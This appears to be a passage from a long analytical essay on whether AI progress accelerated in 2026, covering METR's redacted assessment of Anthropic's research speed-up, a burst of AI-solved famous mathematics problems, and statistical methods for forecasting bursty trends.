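Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It belonged to a new family of models larger than Opus, previously the company's largest. METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, compared with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. People disagreed about whether progress had sped up again, as it had with reasoning models, or whether Anthropic had made a one-off jump by using an unusual amount of compute on a single model.

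At METR's old doubling time of seven months, a time horizon of 12 hours would have grown to 14.6 hours in those two months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have grown to 17.6 hours. The result of "at least 16 hours" fits the faster trend, but it also fits a large jump, because METR had too few long tasks to tell how much higher the true value was.

An unusually large training run would explain a jump but not lasting faster growth. Suppose capability had been rising by 1 point a month until October 2025. These are the gains since then under four invented scenarios:

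| Months after October 2025 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Jump in month 6, then the old rate | 0 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Twice the old rate throughout | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Jump in month 6, then 1.6 times the old rate | 0 | 3 | 12 | 16.8 | 21.6 |

The last three rows are all 12 in month 6, about when Mythos Preview appeared. Only results from later models can distinguish between them, and some of the most useful results came from models that Anthropic had not released.

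### METR's assessment

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work as equal to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

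In an assessment published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. Lewis's objection applies here, since one reasonable choice of assumptions removes nearly all of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate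 fell to 1.4.

METR therefore treated "about twice" as a judgement that also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team agreed with it, and METR said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Even so, the estimate was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

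METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said that some experiments had not seemed worth a day or two of programming, but that staff now test many more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers reported "signs of life".

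### What unreleased models add

The unreleased models are the best evidence against a one-off jump. METR could place them on the same timeline as the public models by using the date when most Anthropic employees gained access to each one. The newer internal models score too highly for progress to have leapt once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old speed. Mowshowitz points out that someone could argue this from the public models alone. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

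In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data still fit a substantial jump at Mythos Preview followed by moderately faster growth, with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 if the new slope started ten weeks later, to allow time for the model to affect research. dprkay found it hard not to assume a jump because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7.

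The difference matters for forecasts. The last row of the table gains 21.6 points in a year, 1.8 times the old rate, but by the end it is growing at only 1.6 times the old rate. If Anthropic's record has this shape, METR's figure combines a jump that is already over with a smaller lasting change. But dprkay guesses that the speed-up was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached about 2 times only recently, which would mean progress was still accelerating in the autumn.

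There are too few models to choose between these shapes with confidence. dprkay also suspects that some of the unreleased models are other versions of public ones, built on the same pre-training. Their scores differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. If these models are near-copies, they add less evidence than their number on the graph suggests.

### What the redactions leave unchecked

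Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could describe the missing material only in general terms, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

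Outsiders can examine the trend in AECI scores, but they cannot check why METR ruled out training compute or how it arrived at 80%. One researcher's published explanation for the speed-up reads, in full, "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]". In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers it significant that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the bottleneck analysis.

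METR also did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic's public reports can leave out important details. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version, and said that this estimate was more likely too high than too low but that it was plausible the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that catastrophic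 risks from the models of mid-July were low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's policy sets another threshold, for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's assessment that the company already had. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her conclusion depends on the baseline. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. Progress twice as fast as in that slow period may still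 be less than twice the fastest sustained rate.

### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. She treats progress as growth in effective compute, which is the sum of growth in training compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency. AI has not made training compute grow any faster, so all of the extra growth must come from the better algorithms it helps researchers find.

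For example, suppose that compute supplied 40% of past growth and algorithms supplied 60%. If total growth doubles while compute stays on trend, then algorithmic growth must rise by a factor of

(2 − 0.4) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 2.7

Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to compute supplying between a third and a half of past growth. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

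The next step allows for experiments. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so faster researchers alone do not speed up discovery in proportion. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas function, the special case of the earlier production function in which σ is 1, and gives compute and labour equal weight:

research effort = √(compute × labour)

If experimental compute stays on its old trend, labour must rise by the square of the factor by which effort rises. Raising effort by a factor of 2 to 3 therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. In the example above, it takes about 7 times as much.

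Cotra's last step allows for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so each further gain takes more work. Because hiring continues at roughly its old rate, AI has to provide a growing boost to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra estimates that after several months the boost may have reached about tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain. A tenfold boost means that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every day in the outside world. This helps more than having ten times as many staff, because large teams waste effort on coordination.

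The result is very sensitive to the first number. The table below keeps compute's 40% share, attributes the whole speed-up to AI, and leaves out the final allowance for diminishing returns:

| Overall speed-up | Required rise in algorithmic growth | Required rise in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1.9 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 18.8 |

METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3x or 3x, and the required labour varies eightfold over that range. If AI caused only 80% of a doubling in pace, then AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, and the required increase in labour falls from 7.1x to 5.4x.

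The labour required also depends on the production function. A 2.7-fold rise in effort takes about 5 times the labour if σ is 2, where labour can replace compute more easily, but no amount of labour is enough if σ is one half. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ were 2.58 and roughly zero. If METR is right about both the size and cause of the speed-up, either the lower estimate is wrong or AI is also getting more out of each experiment.

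### Do researchers really work ten times faster?

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave a similar number, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This does not contradict METR's estimate that progress only doubled because, as Cotra argues, a large gain for individuals can become a much smaller gain for the company. But the match is weak support because the polls were emoji votes, and METR itself treated them as very loose evidence.

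Earlier surveys had similar problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people have difficulty judging their own speed-up. The report had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. After Anthropic published a survey suggesting that Mythos had made employees four times as productive, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

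Output of code gives a lower but firmer estimate. In July, METR (2026) considered what it would mean if Anthropic's researchers were producing 8 times as much code as before. If coding once took up half of their time and AI helped with nothing else, a Cobb–Douglas function gives

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

so researchers would be 2.8 times as productive. Other standard economic models also gave more than 2. All of this assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. By the same formula, a tenfold gain from coding alone would require 100 times as much code. Cotra's figure is therefore plausible only if AI also helps a great deal with the rest of the job, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

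### When feedback makes growth accelerate

Better AI speeds up AI research, which leads to better AI. Cotra's simple extrapolation of this loop gives superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. But a feedback loop does not always make growth accelerate, because discoveries also get harder to find.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's 2025 report, use a condition that compares the two effects. Let r be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research, and that software twice as good provides twice as much research labour. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but the work goes twice as fast:

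time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and progress accelerates. If r is less than 1, each takes longer. Starting from a first doubling that takes 12 months, successive doublings would take:

| Value of r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |
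| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |

When r is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 41 months. That is impossible, so some limit outside the formula would have to slow progress before then.

A shortage of chips makes the condition harder to meet. If compute and labour matter equally, as Cotra assumes, and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling AI labour multiplies research effort by only 1.4. Progress then accelerates only if r is greater than 2, and the top row of the table would stay at 12 months. But the supply of chips keeps growing, which drives progress even when feedback alone could not.

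Another obstacle is that training each new generation of AI can take months, however quickly researchers think. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not necessarily to stop it from accelerating, since better algorithms can also shorten training runs.

Anthropic has not reached the situation the condition describes, because people still do essential parts of the research. A doubled pace also doesn't show whether r is above 1. By Cotra's reasoning, AI's help must already be growing just to keep the pace steady, so a steeper but straight line would fit a rough balance between feedback and diminishing returns. If successive models rose further and further above that line, that would be evidence of accelerating feedback. METR's public graph cannot yet show this, because there is only about a year of data and the error in each score is large.

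### Tests and real research

Naam argues that forecasts of runaway progress rely on tests that are much tidier than real research. For the best model available in September, the 80% horizon extrapolated from ECI scores was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure for real work and 177 times Google's, which puts Google's figure at about nine minutes. He also says that the original version of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid self-improvement, predicts horizons more than 110 times as long as either company measured.

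The largest ratios overstate the difference between tests and real work because they compare OpenAI's and Google's models with a stronger model. The ratio for matched models was 33 at OpenAI, so the choice of model accounts for the remaining factor of four.

AI can speed up research a lot even if its horizon on real work is short. An experiment that once took two days to program consists of many small pieces, which a researcher can hand to AI and then check. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, so it does not conflict with poor results on messier ones. Naam's critique weakens Cotra's extrapolation more than it weakens METR's measurement. AI would have to take over the parts of research that are hardest to specify for feedback to run without people, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing much more slowly than the forecasts imply.

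One reply to Naam is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic has not published comparable data. Naam calls this omission irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. A series of internal horizons from Anthropic, covering the months before and after October 2025, would be a better test than any evidence now public.

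### Tuning to benchmarks

Anthropic's scores might also have risen faster because the company got better at preparing its models for tests. dprkay notes that developers respond to benchmarks, while benchmark designers respond to the latest models. This could make an index follow straight lines that do not reflect underlying ability. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, so fewer questions can separate the newest models.

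METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the measured acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The second would weaken the charge that Anthropic tunes to benchmarks, but the public data do not support either explanation more than the other.

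METR's best answer to this objection is that it did not rely on benchmarks alone. Anthropic also shared measures of pre-training and reinforcement learning with METR, along with forecasts for a future model. This evidence could show whether the models had really improved, but readers cannot see it.

### Temporary causes

Even a real speed-up could have a one-time cause. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that had turned to METR's assessment by late 2026, suggests that reasoning models explain both this break and the one in 2024. On this account, the 2024 speed-up was mainly OpenAI's and looked industry-wide because OpenAI then held the lead. Anthropic's public ECI scores show no break that year but do show one in late 2025, again about twofold, after which Anthropic caught up and took the lead. Each company sped up once, so the overall frontier is not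 advancing four times as fast as before 2024. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause.

When a faster-growing company takes the lead, the combined growth of all companies can appear to accelerate even if no single company's growth has. Todd shows this with revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of about 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. METR's main estimate avoids this particular problem because it compares Anthropic with its own past.

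The steepness of Anthropic's trends gives a rough argument against nostalgebraist. On dprkay's version of the graph, the recent trend is about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15, close to the 14 points a year that reasoning models have gained on the public ECI. If the two indices use comparable units, which is unclear, Anthropic was already improving at the faster, post-2024 pace before its own break, and it sped up again in late 2025. Nostalgebraist, however, reads the public scores as showing an earlier Anthropic trend only slightly steeper than OpenAI's old one.

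Other possible causes would also fade. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year, but experienced people are scarce. Reinforcement learning may already use so much of the training compute that its share cannot double again, which is also why *METR Time Horizons* expected a slowdown. Cost may also limit AI assistance. In August, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers each used about $7,500 worth of AI a day, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, dprkay expects that usage can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable.

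METR replies that other factors were important at the start of the year, but AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October. That would explain how a temporary boost could give way to a lasting one without a visible break, but METR's reasons are mostly redacted. OpenAI's next models offer a public test, because its researchers also use capable AI agents. If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI's progress should speed up for a second time. If Anthropic was only catching up on reinforcement learning, OpenAI's progress should continue at roughly the same pace as since 2024.

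## The wave of solved mathematics problems in 2026

Anthropic's models may have improved twice as fast in 2026 as before, but the number of famous mathematics problems solved rose far more. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before the analysis appeared in early December. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no year had more than four.

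AI Impacts' formula gives the size of the burst. Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years means an earlier rate of at most 0.91 a year, which would have produced about half a solution in six months:

years of progress = (32 − 0.5) ÷ 0.91 ≈ 35

The burst was therefore equal to about 35 years or more of progress at the earlier rate. That passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, which neither AlexNet nor the first reasoning models reached. But human mathematicians set the earlier rate, and a count of solved problems measures results rather than ability. AI's ability could have risen fairly steadily while the results came in a burst.

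### From the first disproofs to the Riemann hypothesis

| Date in 2026 | Result | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | An OpenAI model |
| 19 July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions | Claude Fable 5 |
| 1 August | New results on ten long-standing problems | An internal version of GPT-6 Astra |
| 6 October | Solutions or progress on 372 problems | An unreleased OpenAI model |
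| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Internal Claude models |

The unit distance problem, which OpenAI (2026) dates to 1946, is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The May and July results each disproved a conjecture, but djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

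In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts at once. It had given its model about 4,000 problems and reported progress on 372 of them, or 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put full solutions at 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases at another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he expected some uses to follow if people came to understand the new ideas.

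One of the October manuscripts proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, all have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians already knew that the real parts lie between 0 and 1. The manuscript proved that none is above 7/8 and, by symmetry, that none is below 1/8, which ruled out a quarter of that range. Nobody had previously ruled out a band of any fixed width.

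On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the full hypothesis. He had guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

A weaker version of the result came first, as Christiano's argument would predict, but only six weeks earlier, after 167 years. Yudkowsky's reply fits this case well, since such a late precursor gives hardly any warning.

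### Weak points of the count

The number of papers that mention a problem is only loosely related to how hard or important the problem is. Problems in large fields collect more mentions, and so do problems whose answers other papers assume. The ranking could also undercount past solutions. A problem solved in 1995 had less time to collect mentions as an open problem than one that stayed open until 2026, so it is less likely to be in the top 100.

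The burst would still be substantial even if earlier solutions had been heavily undercounted. If the usual rate had been four a year, equal to the old record, the 32 solutions would amount to (32 − 2) ÷ 4 = 7.5 years of progress.

The number of important problems solved depends on the ranking. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models judge which of two is more important. According to Leech and colleagues, the October release alone included proofs for 90 of those 500, or 18%. ProofAtlas also classifies 243 problems as open with special cases solved, so counting only full solutions leaves out a lot of partial progress.

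Some of the solutions also depend on others. One October manuscript shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in rational numbers. The proof relies on two other results from the same release. The 32 solved problems may therefore represent fewer than 32 separate advances.

### What the graded tests show

FrontierMath gives every model the same problems, so it tracks ability better than a count of announcements. Tier 4 is its hardest part. The first three scores below come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and the last comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

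| Model | Tier 4 score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | below 10% | below −2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 3.9 |

The score rose from below 10% to 98% in about ten months, between the releases of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is very fast, but the table probably overstates the rise, because Opus 4.5 may not have been the best model at mathematics when it came out and the later scores are on a revised version of the tier.

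The ECI, a broader measure, shows no jump. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 166 on the ECI and a record 170 on its mathematics-only version. The ECI trend for reasoning models was 161.5 in late May and rising by 14 points a year, which predicts about 165.5 for early September. GPT-6 Astra was half a point above that, or about two weeks ahead of the trend.

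Tests on new research problems also show a more gradual rise. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems ten problems whose solutions the problem-setters already know. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reported that an internal OpenAI model probably solved at least five in February. In October, First Proof (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of a new set, two more than OpenAI's model in the previous round. The best system, which calls the model many times and checks its work, went from seven to nine. A difference of two problems could be luck, but a large leap in ability between rounds should have produced a larger difference.

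AI clearly improved quickly at mathematics in 2026. Famous problems were being solved about 70 times as fast as before, but none of these tests shows a change that large.

### How steady progress can produce a wave

A steady rise in ability can produce a wave of solutions if many problems are about equally hard. Suppose the difficulty of 1,000 problems follows a bell curve, and ability is measured on the same scale, with zero at the average difficulty. An AI system's ability rises by one standard deviation a year, and the system solves every problem whose difficulty is at or below its ability.

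| Year | Ability | Solved in total | Newly solved | Newly solved, leaving out those people had already solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 23 | 22 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 159 | 136 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 500 | 341 | 341 |
| 5 | 1 | 841 | 341 | 341 |
| 6 | 2 | 977 | 136 | 136 |
| 7 | 3 | 999 | 22 | 22 |

The number of newly solved problems rises, peaks and falls, even though ability rises by the same amount every year. The last column assumes that people had already solved every problem with a difficulty below −1. Under this assumption, the AI system solves no open problems for three years and 341 in the fourth. The wave starts abruptly because open problems are the ones people have not solved.

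In reality, the boundary is less sharp, because some fairly easy problems stay open when few people have tried them. One would expect AI to solve those first. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest successes in mathematics by August were on problems posed by Paul Erdős. This may be because Erdős left so many problems that hundreds are still open, and mathematicians are unlikely to have worked hard on all of them.

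The proofs also suggest that there was a stock of unsolved problems that known methods could solve once someone combined them. According to Leech and colleagues, the October paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer writes that a trick from his work appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

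If this explanation is right and the difficulty of OpenAI's 4,000 problems follows a bell curve, the wave should grow before it shrinks. A model that made progress on 9% of the problems would have an ability 1.3 standard deviations below the difficulty of the average problem, and a further gain of one standard deviation would raise the share to 37%. But nobody has measured how difficulty is distributed among open problems. If the remaining ones are mostly far harder, the wave could fade much sooner.

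### Publishing in batches

OpenAI released its October results on a single day, which made progress look more sudden than it was. A company that solved 60 problems a month but published only twice a year would show nothing for five months and then 360 results at once.

Releasing results in batches does not change the six-month total, however. Batching can explain why October stood out, but not why 32 famous problems were solved in half a year when fewer than one a year had been solved before. Companies would have had to hold back results for years to create that jump, and the models of those years were far too weak to produce them. OpenAI does not seem to have waited long in October either, since the manuscripts on the zeta function and on equations in fractions are dated 30 September and 6 October.

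Companies also choose which results to announce. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI companies announce successes but not failures. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried. The October release did give that number, which makes it much more useful as evidence.

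### More attempts

A company that tries 4,000 problems will solve more than a company that tries ten, even with the same model. At October's rate, ten problems would have yielded about one result. Repeated attempts also help. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred tries. People outside the companies have joined in, and Left to Solve's *57,410 open math problems, attacked by AI agents* lets anyone set an AI agent to work on its list.

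But most of the October results took only a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. OpenAI could have afforded that in any recent year, so the earlier obstacle was that no model was good enough to make the attempts worthwhile.

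Effort probably mattered more for the most famous problems. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for the result on the zeta function, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computation. A mathematician also guided the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### A jump in one unreleased model

The unreleased model behind the October results might have been well ahead of the trend. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other systems solved none. The unreleased model fully solved about 6% of OpenAI's list, possibly at a similar cost.

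The two rates are hard to compare. Bloom picked his 68 problems from 652 for their interest and difficulty, and only a complete proof in Lean counted. The success rate also varies greatly with the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI gave no benchmark scores for the new model in its October statement, and FrontierMath could hardly have shown an improvement, because GPT-6 Astra had already scored 98% on the hardest tier.

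A jump in that one model could explain part of October's total, but not the whole wave. OpenAI had solved major problems with earlier models, and Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with its own. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) says Google had also reported advances by September. Most likely, several companies' models improved quickly and became able to solve many open problems at about the same time, and OpenAI then tried thousands of problems at once. Running later models on Bloom's 68 problems with the same budget would test this, since fixing the list and the budget removes the effects of selection and extra effort.

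### What people expected

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to find than forecasts of how many open problems AI would solve. Epoch AI forecast that models would score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. They fell well short, but Claude Fable 5, in use by July 2026, scored 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest. The forecast was therefore about half a year too early.

Expectations about particular theorems were much further off. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, had thought of the October result on the zeta function as "complete science fiction". Even with a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores, he could not have predicted the result, because nobody knew what score a model would need to prove such a theorem.

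## How to forecast a rising curve with bursts and setbacks

Extending a straight line has predicted AI progress very well over some periods and very badly over others. A forecaster can use the line without relying on it completely by taking five steps:

1. Choose a measure, and a scale on which its past growth is roughly straight.
2. Fit a simple baseline, usually a straight line.
3. Test the baseline on results that came later than the data behind it.
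4. List the ways the trend could break, and give each a probability.
5. State a range as well as a central value, for a particular date.

### Choosing a measure and testing a line

Progress can look nearly complete on one measure and barely begun on another. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which models play the strategy video game Slay the Spire. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model wins 20%, while top human players win about 85%. Extending either win rate as a straight line would be risky, because the first is already near 100% and the second has only just risen above zero.

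The ECI avoids most of this problem by combining many benchmarks, but a single score hides differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics version of the index, yet Lee reports that it scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A high score also doesn't mean a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the ECI, but none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Forecasting the automation of jobs therefore requires a different data series.

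AI Impacts fits a baseline by taking the average rate between the first and last points, a method simple enough to test by hand. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, the ECI record rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Extending that rate to June 2026 gives 162.4, and the record that month was 162.5. The six records in between were about a point off the line on average.

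The same method fails badly when applied to an earlier period. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the record rose by 3 points a year. Extending that rate to August 2025 gives 133, but GPT-5 scored 150. Reasoning models arrived three months after the fitted data ended, and the earlier scores showed no sign of them.

Both tests benefit from hindsight. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results come in, so a forecaster at the time would have had slightly different numbers. Starting the successful line at o1-mini also assumes the forecaster already knew that a new trend had begun.

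A fairer test repeats the forecast from many starting dates, as Epoch AI did when it compared eight curves. Two of its precautions are worth copying. It decided in advance to judge curves mainly by their errors over six months, so it could not pick whichever period favoured a particular curve. It also named a leading group of curves instead of a single winner when the results were close.

### Why bursts can average out

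A straight line can predict well even if every advance behind it is abrupt. Suppose that advances arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of λ a year. Their sizes vary, with mean m and standard deviation s. Over t years, the expected number of advances is λt and the expected progress is λtm. The variance of that progress is

variance = λt × (m² + s²)

The m² term comes from chance in how many advances arrive, and the s² term from chance in how large they are. Write c for s ÷ m, the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean. Dividing the standard deviation of total progress by its expected value gives

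relative fluctuation = √((1 + c²) ÷ (λt))

With c equal to 1, the typical fluctuation is:

| Advances a year | Over 1 year | Over 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141% | 71% |
| 12 | 41% | 20% |
| 100 | 14% | 7% |

A field that averages one advance a year looks bursty and has no advances in 37% of years, while a field that averages a hundred looks almost smooth, although each advance is just as sudden. Quadrupling either the rate of advances or the length of the period halves the fluctuation relative to the average.

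The ECI has risen more steadily than its visible steps suggest. The record rose at 14.8 points a year up to GPT-5 and at 14.9 over the following ten months. Reasoning models set 13 records up to June 2026, and the 12 steps between them came at about seven a year and averaged 2.2 points, with c around 0.7. If such steps arrived independently at random, a year's progress would typically differ from the average by nearly half, or about 7 points. Two periods are not much evidence, but their similar rates are consistent with each model combining many smaller advances, and release dates only determining when the public sees them.

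Bursts average out less well when they arrive together. Suppose twelve advances a year came in four batches of three, perhaps because every company was waiting for the same new chips. If c is 1 for the individual advances, the fluctuation over one year would rise from 41% to 58%.

Advances of very unequal size are a more serious problem. Suppose that twelve advances arrive each year, of which 99% are worth 1 point and 1% are worth 100. Then c is about 5, and the fluctuation is 146% over one year and 73% over four. The period would have to be 53 years long for the fluctuation to fall to 20%.

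A few years of steady growth would probably mislead a forecaster in this field. Progress averages 24 points a year, and half of it comes from rare large advances, but 62% of four-year periods contain none of these. A forecaster looking at such a period would see steady growth of about 12 points a year and might confidently extend it. One large advance would then add more than eight years of ordinary progress at once. The large jumps that AI Impacts found in other technologies made up a smaller share, 14% of all progress.

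The formula fails for some distributions of advance sizes. Suppose the chance of an advance larger than x falls in proportion to 1 ÷ x^α. If α is 2 or less, the standard deviation of the sizes is infinite. Total progress may still become steadier over time, but more slowly than the square root implies. If α is 1 or less, the mean is also infinite, and the largest advance can make up a substantial share of all progress no matter how long one waits. Years of smooth growth cannot rule out such distributions, because the large advances that would reveal them may not have happened yet.

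### Three kinds of setback

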